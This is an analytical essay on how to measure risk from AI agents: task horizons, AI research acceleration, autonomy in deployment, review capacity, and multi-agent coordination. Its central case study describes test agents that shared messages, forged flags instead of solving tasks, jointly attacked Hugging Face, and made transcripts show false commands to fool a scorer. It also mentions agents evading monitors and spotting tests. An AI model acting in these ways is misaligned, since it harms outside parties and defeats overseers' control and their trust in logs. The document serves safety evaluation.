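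METR therefore still considered twenty hours safe, rather than the point where danger begins. It also had reasons other than the time horizon. It had seen agents solve hour-long programming tasks but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. It also argued that, at least in some areas, checking and correcting an agent's code probably takes more than 10% as long as writing it by hand. If a researcher must spend six minutes checking code that would have taken an hour to write, the speedup can't exceed tenfold, even if the agent writes instantly. A larger speedup would require agents reliable enough to need almost no checking.

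The safety margin shrank quickly. By March 2026, METR had measured a task horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, close to the worst case it had forecast for OpenAI. By November, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks. They have passed the level that METR's argument covered. This doesn't show that they are dangerous, but a claim that current models are safe needs a new argument.

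The main weakness of an hour threshold is that the measurement is least reliable near the threshold. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent. This horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without some tasks that METR suspected were faulty. The test could therefore hardly have confirmed that a model had reached 20 hours.

Reasonable measurement choices also changed the result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised its horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting reward hacks as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR estimated less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness, though on a slightly different set of tasks. If the human times contain the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a measured horizon of 20 hours could be anything from 9 to 46 hours.

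METR's conclusion also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. For example, OpenAI said that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. A threshold set in hours would need similar assurances, because a model that deliberately did badly on the test would appear to have a short horizon.

### From hours to acceleration

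In 2026, the debate over Anthropic's models shifted from task horizons to how much AI was speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its employees used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

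METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations, and the lack of public reports to the contrary, suggested that the model couldn't automate a key field. So capability tests still mattered when Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version of Anthropic's next risk report, in August, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

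METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

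Acceleration is closer to the feared outcome than a time horizon, because it depends on the whole research process, including the parts that agents do badly. But a company can measure acceleration only after it has begun, and the measurement is no more exact than a time horizon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Its estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, well to either side of a threshold of 2, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

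The cause of an acceleration can also be unclear. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, a weakness this measure shares with METR's time horizons.

The two measures work best in sequence. A developer can use a rising horizon as a warning before agents have changed its research, then use an acceleration estimate to check whether the warning was right. The early warning depends on somebody measuring the horizon in time. METR has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that people use to assess risks from autonomous AI. In May 2026, its public list had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

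### Accidents during ordinary use

Accidents depend on what people let an agent do, and horizons describe only its capability. A natural measure of how much people let an agent do is how long it works before somebody intervenes, since working longer gives it more chances to do damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured this time and also rated how risky agents' actions were.

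The study used two sources. The first was Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions and time each stretch from when Claude started working to when it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Anthropic calls this stretch a "turn", although it can include many replies by the model. The second source was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. This sample covers far more kinds of use, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's requests into sessions, so Claude rated each call separately for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10.

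| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median stretch in Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one stretch in 1,000, October 2025 | Under 25 minutes |
| Length exceeded by one stretch in 1,000, January 2026 | Over 45 minutes |
| Tool calls with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% |
| Tool calls with some apparent human involvement | 73% |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

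The longest stretches grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may all have contributed to the growth.

Running time is a poor measure of accident risk, partly because a faster model can take the same actions in less time. Tasks rated as more autonomous were also not always rated as riskier. Routine checks on whether computer systems were running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 and 4.8. An agent that checks a server all night is therefore probably safer than one that moves chemicals for a minute under close instruction.

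The share of irreversible actions is more informative, but the 0.8% figure is per action, and a run contains many. If every action had the same independent chance of being irreversible, a run of 42 tool calls, the average in *Interlock*, would have a 29% chance of containing at least one irreversible action, and a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance. The chance is surely lower for most runs, because irreversible actions are concentrated in certain uses, such as sending emails to customers. Anthropic couldn't link calls into runs, so it couldn't count how many runs contain an irreversible action.

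A more basic problem with counting irreversible actions is that reversibility doesn't determine how much harm an action does. Most emails to customers can't be taken back but do no harm, while a reversible change to a dataset can do a lot of harm if nobody notices it for months. The count is therefore most useful alongside the time a company usually needs to detect a mistake.

Claude sometimes rated actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share of supervised actions is probably lower than 73%. The researchers couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and they suspect many of the riskiest calls were security tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find. The data end in early 2026, before many of today's models came out.

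### When agents produce more than people can check

Suppose an agent takes two actions a minute and a person needs a minute to check each one. One reviewer can check half the work of one agent, or 5% of the work of ten. Ten agents working for an hour create as much to review as one agent working for ten hours. Because the reviewer's workload depends on total output, agent-hours are a better warning sign than the length of any one run.

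In Anthropic's study, human involvement fell as tasks became more complex. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

Users also approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, although harder tasks could also have led to more interruptions.

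Agents can reduce the need for supervision by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps only when the agent recognizes that it is uncertain, so it doesn't prevent mistakes the agent makes confidently.

Two research updates listed in METR's *Notes* suggest how much work reviewing code has become. One cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. If review had previously taken a tenth of a developer's time, and each line still took as long to check, it would now take 80%. The other update found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests, so automated tests can't simply replace those reviewers.

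However, raw volume can exaggerate the problem. A thousand routine edits may need less attention than one decision about who can access a database, and reviewers don't have to read everything. Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action, because such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says people must be able to intervene when it matters.

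A company could therefore estimate how many hours of review its agents' important actions need and compare that with the hours its reviewers have. If the hours needed stay above the hours available, the company has to run fewer agents, hire more reviewers or accept unchecked work. The estimate would be rough and would not show whether reviewers catch the mistakes they look for, but it would reveal a backlog that neither a 27-hour horizon nor a 45-minute session can show.

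### Misbehavior across many runs

Measuring one run at a time isn't enough, because agents in separate runs can work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how agents that were supposed to work alone carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face together.

On 8 July, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that got stuck discovered that they all installed software through the same server and could leave one another messages by creating folders there. The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task.

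About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

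The attack passed from agent to agent. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. The next morning, it discovered that a specially prepared dataset could make Hugging Face's server reveal unrelated data. A second agent reproduced the trick and posted it, and hundreds of others joined in. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

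The length of an agent's run limits the size of a project only if the agent's knowledge is lost when the run ends. If the agent can leave notes for others, a hundred-hour project can be split into a hundred one-hour runs, done one after another or at the same time, and an alarm that goes off when a run reaches ten hours won't go off. In the Hugging Face case, some agents set up automatic messages to tell the others about the scorer after their own runs had ended.

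The result of a single run can be just as misleading. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, for instance by trying to take down the software they were supposed to attack. In a list of scores, such a run looks like an ordinary failure, even though it was an experiment for the group.

An agent's behavior when alone also doesn't predict how it will act among other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part in it. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research, and they tended to help their peers. A test of a single agent in a sandbox would miss this peer influence.

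For this risk, evaluators would do better to treat runs as connected when one agent reads what another has written. They could then record how many runs are in the group, how long it stays active, and the length of the longest chain in which each run depends on an earlier one. That length would extend serial depth from a single agent to a group. A coordinator on the board shows why such chains matter. It took over research from the agent that started the board and, in its active periods, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 runs that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

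There is still a case for measuring individual tasks. METR's *Notes* describe a 2025 experiment in which agents tried to solve a second task without a monitor noticing. Harder hidden tasks were easier to detect, so a large project should be difficult to hide in a single run. But small models in the same research learned to evade larger monitors, and if agents divide a hard task among themselves, each monitor may have only easy parts to detect.

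Planning depth may be a poor measure of concealment, because it is hard to observe and because this collaboration seems to have grown step by step from a request for help. Tests designed to provoke misbehavior may also miss concealment. Another of METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell such tests from tests of capability, often because the setting looks fake.

Even a complete log may not be accurate. The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). Every case it found was a small test, and the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR couldn't rule out more extensive tampering. Counts of actions or tokens are only as reliable as the logs they come from, so the logs need to be stored where the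 agents can't change them.

The amount of material was another obstacle. One person would need 194 hours to read 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each, not counting the far longer transcripts. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 of computing and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they thought were often unreliable. One automated search missed tampering by the agent that had started the board.

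Noticing that something was wrong should have been easier. If OpenAI launched 24,000 agents, for example, the 1,200 participants were one in 20, and a reviewer who read 50 random transcripts from start to finish would have had a 92% chance of reading at least one participant's. That would have been enough to raise an alarm, but understanding the attack required following the messages from one run to the next.

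Measuring a group of agents requires knowing how its members communicate. METR says its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and agents also used other message boards. Legitimate teams of agents also share notes, so a large group isn't suspicious in itself. Developers would have to record which channels agents are allowed to use and treat any other connection as an incident, however short the runs are.

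### One headline number or several

The case for a single number is strongest in forecasting, which needs one quantity with a long record. METR's horizons go back to 2019. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the chart but quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A number in hours also reaches people who would never read a technical report. Transformer quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark many people's introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

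Supporters of a profile respond that one number hides too much. Wang, Wen and colleagues argue that no single count of steps can define a long task. Nguyen and Fithian make the more modest proposal of keeping the time horizon but publishing it with diagnostic plots, so that readers can see whether human time predicts difficulty for AI. That check matters more as evaluators add longer tasks. A headline number can also be hard to understand. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review found that people often misinterpreted METR's chart because its measures were complex.

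For a regulator, a rule based on one number is clear and relatively cheap to enforce. Everybody can see when a model exceeds the limit, and a company can't switch to a more flattering measure. But the company can influence the result through its choice of harness or token limit. With the Codex harness, for example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated horizon was less than an hour instead of 2 hours 42 minutes. The rule also wouldn't cover a model with a short horizon that has permission to delete backups.

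A profile would cover that model, but regulators would then have to choose a limit for each measure and decide what to do when the measures disagree. More limits also mean more false alarms. With five independent measures that each give a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will do so 23% of the time. If regulators instead act only when all five measures exceed their limits, they will miss models that are dangerous in only one respect.

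The burden on developers varies just as much. METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one or two weeks to measure a horizon. Its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took 11 weeks and required sensitive data, and METR reports that Anthropic justified its redactions as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A profile that depends on such data may be thorough, but outsiders can't check much of it. Other parts of a profile would take little effort to measure, because a harness can count agent-hours, connections between runs, and actions that somebody has marked as irreversible without paying anyone to attempt a task.

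A single combined score would be the worst compromise, because a good result on one risk could hide a bad one on another. The risks also need different responses. A long horizon is a reason for more capability tests and tighter security around the model. Frequent irreversible actions are a reason to require approvals and backups, a growing review backlog is a reason to run fewer agents, and unexpected links between runs are a reason to isolate them. With separate limits, a regulator or developer could respond to each problem without waiting for the others to appear.
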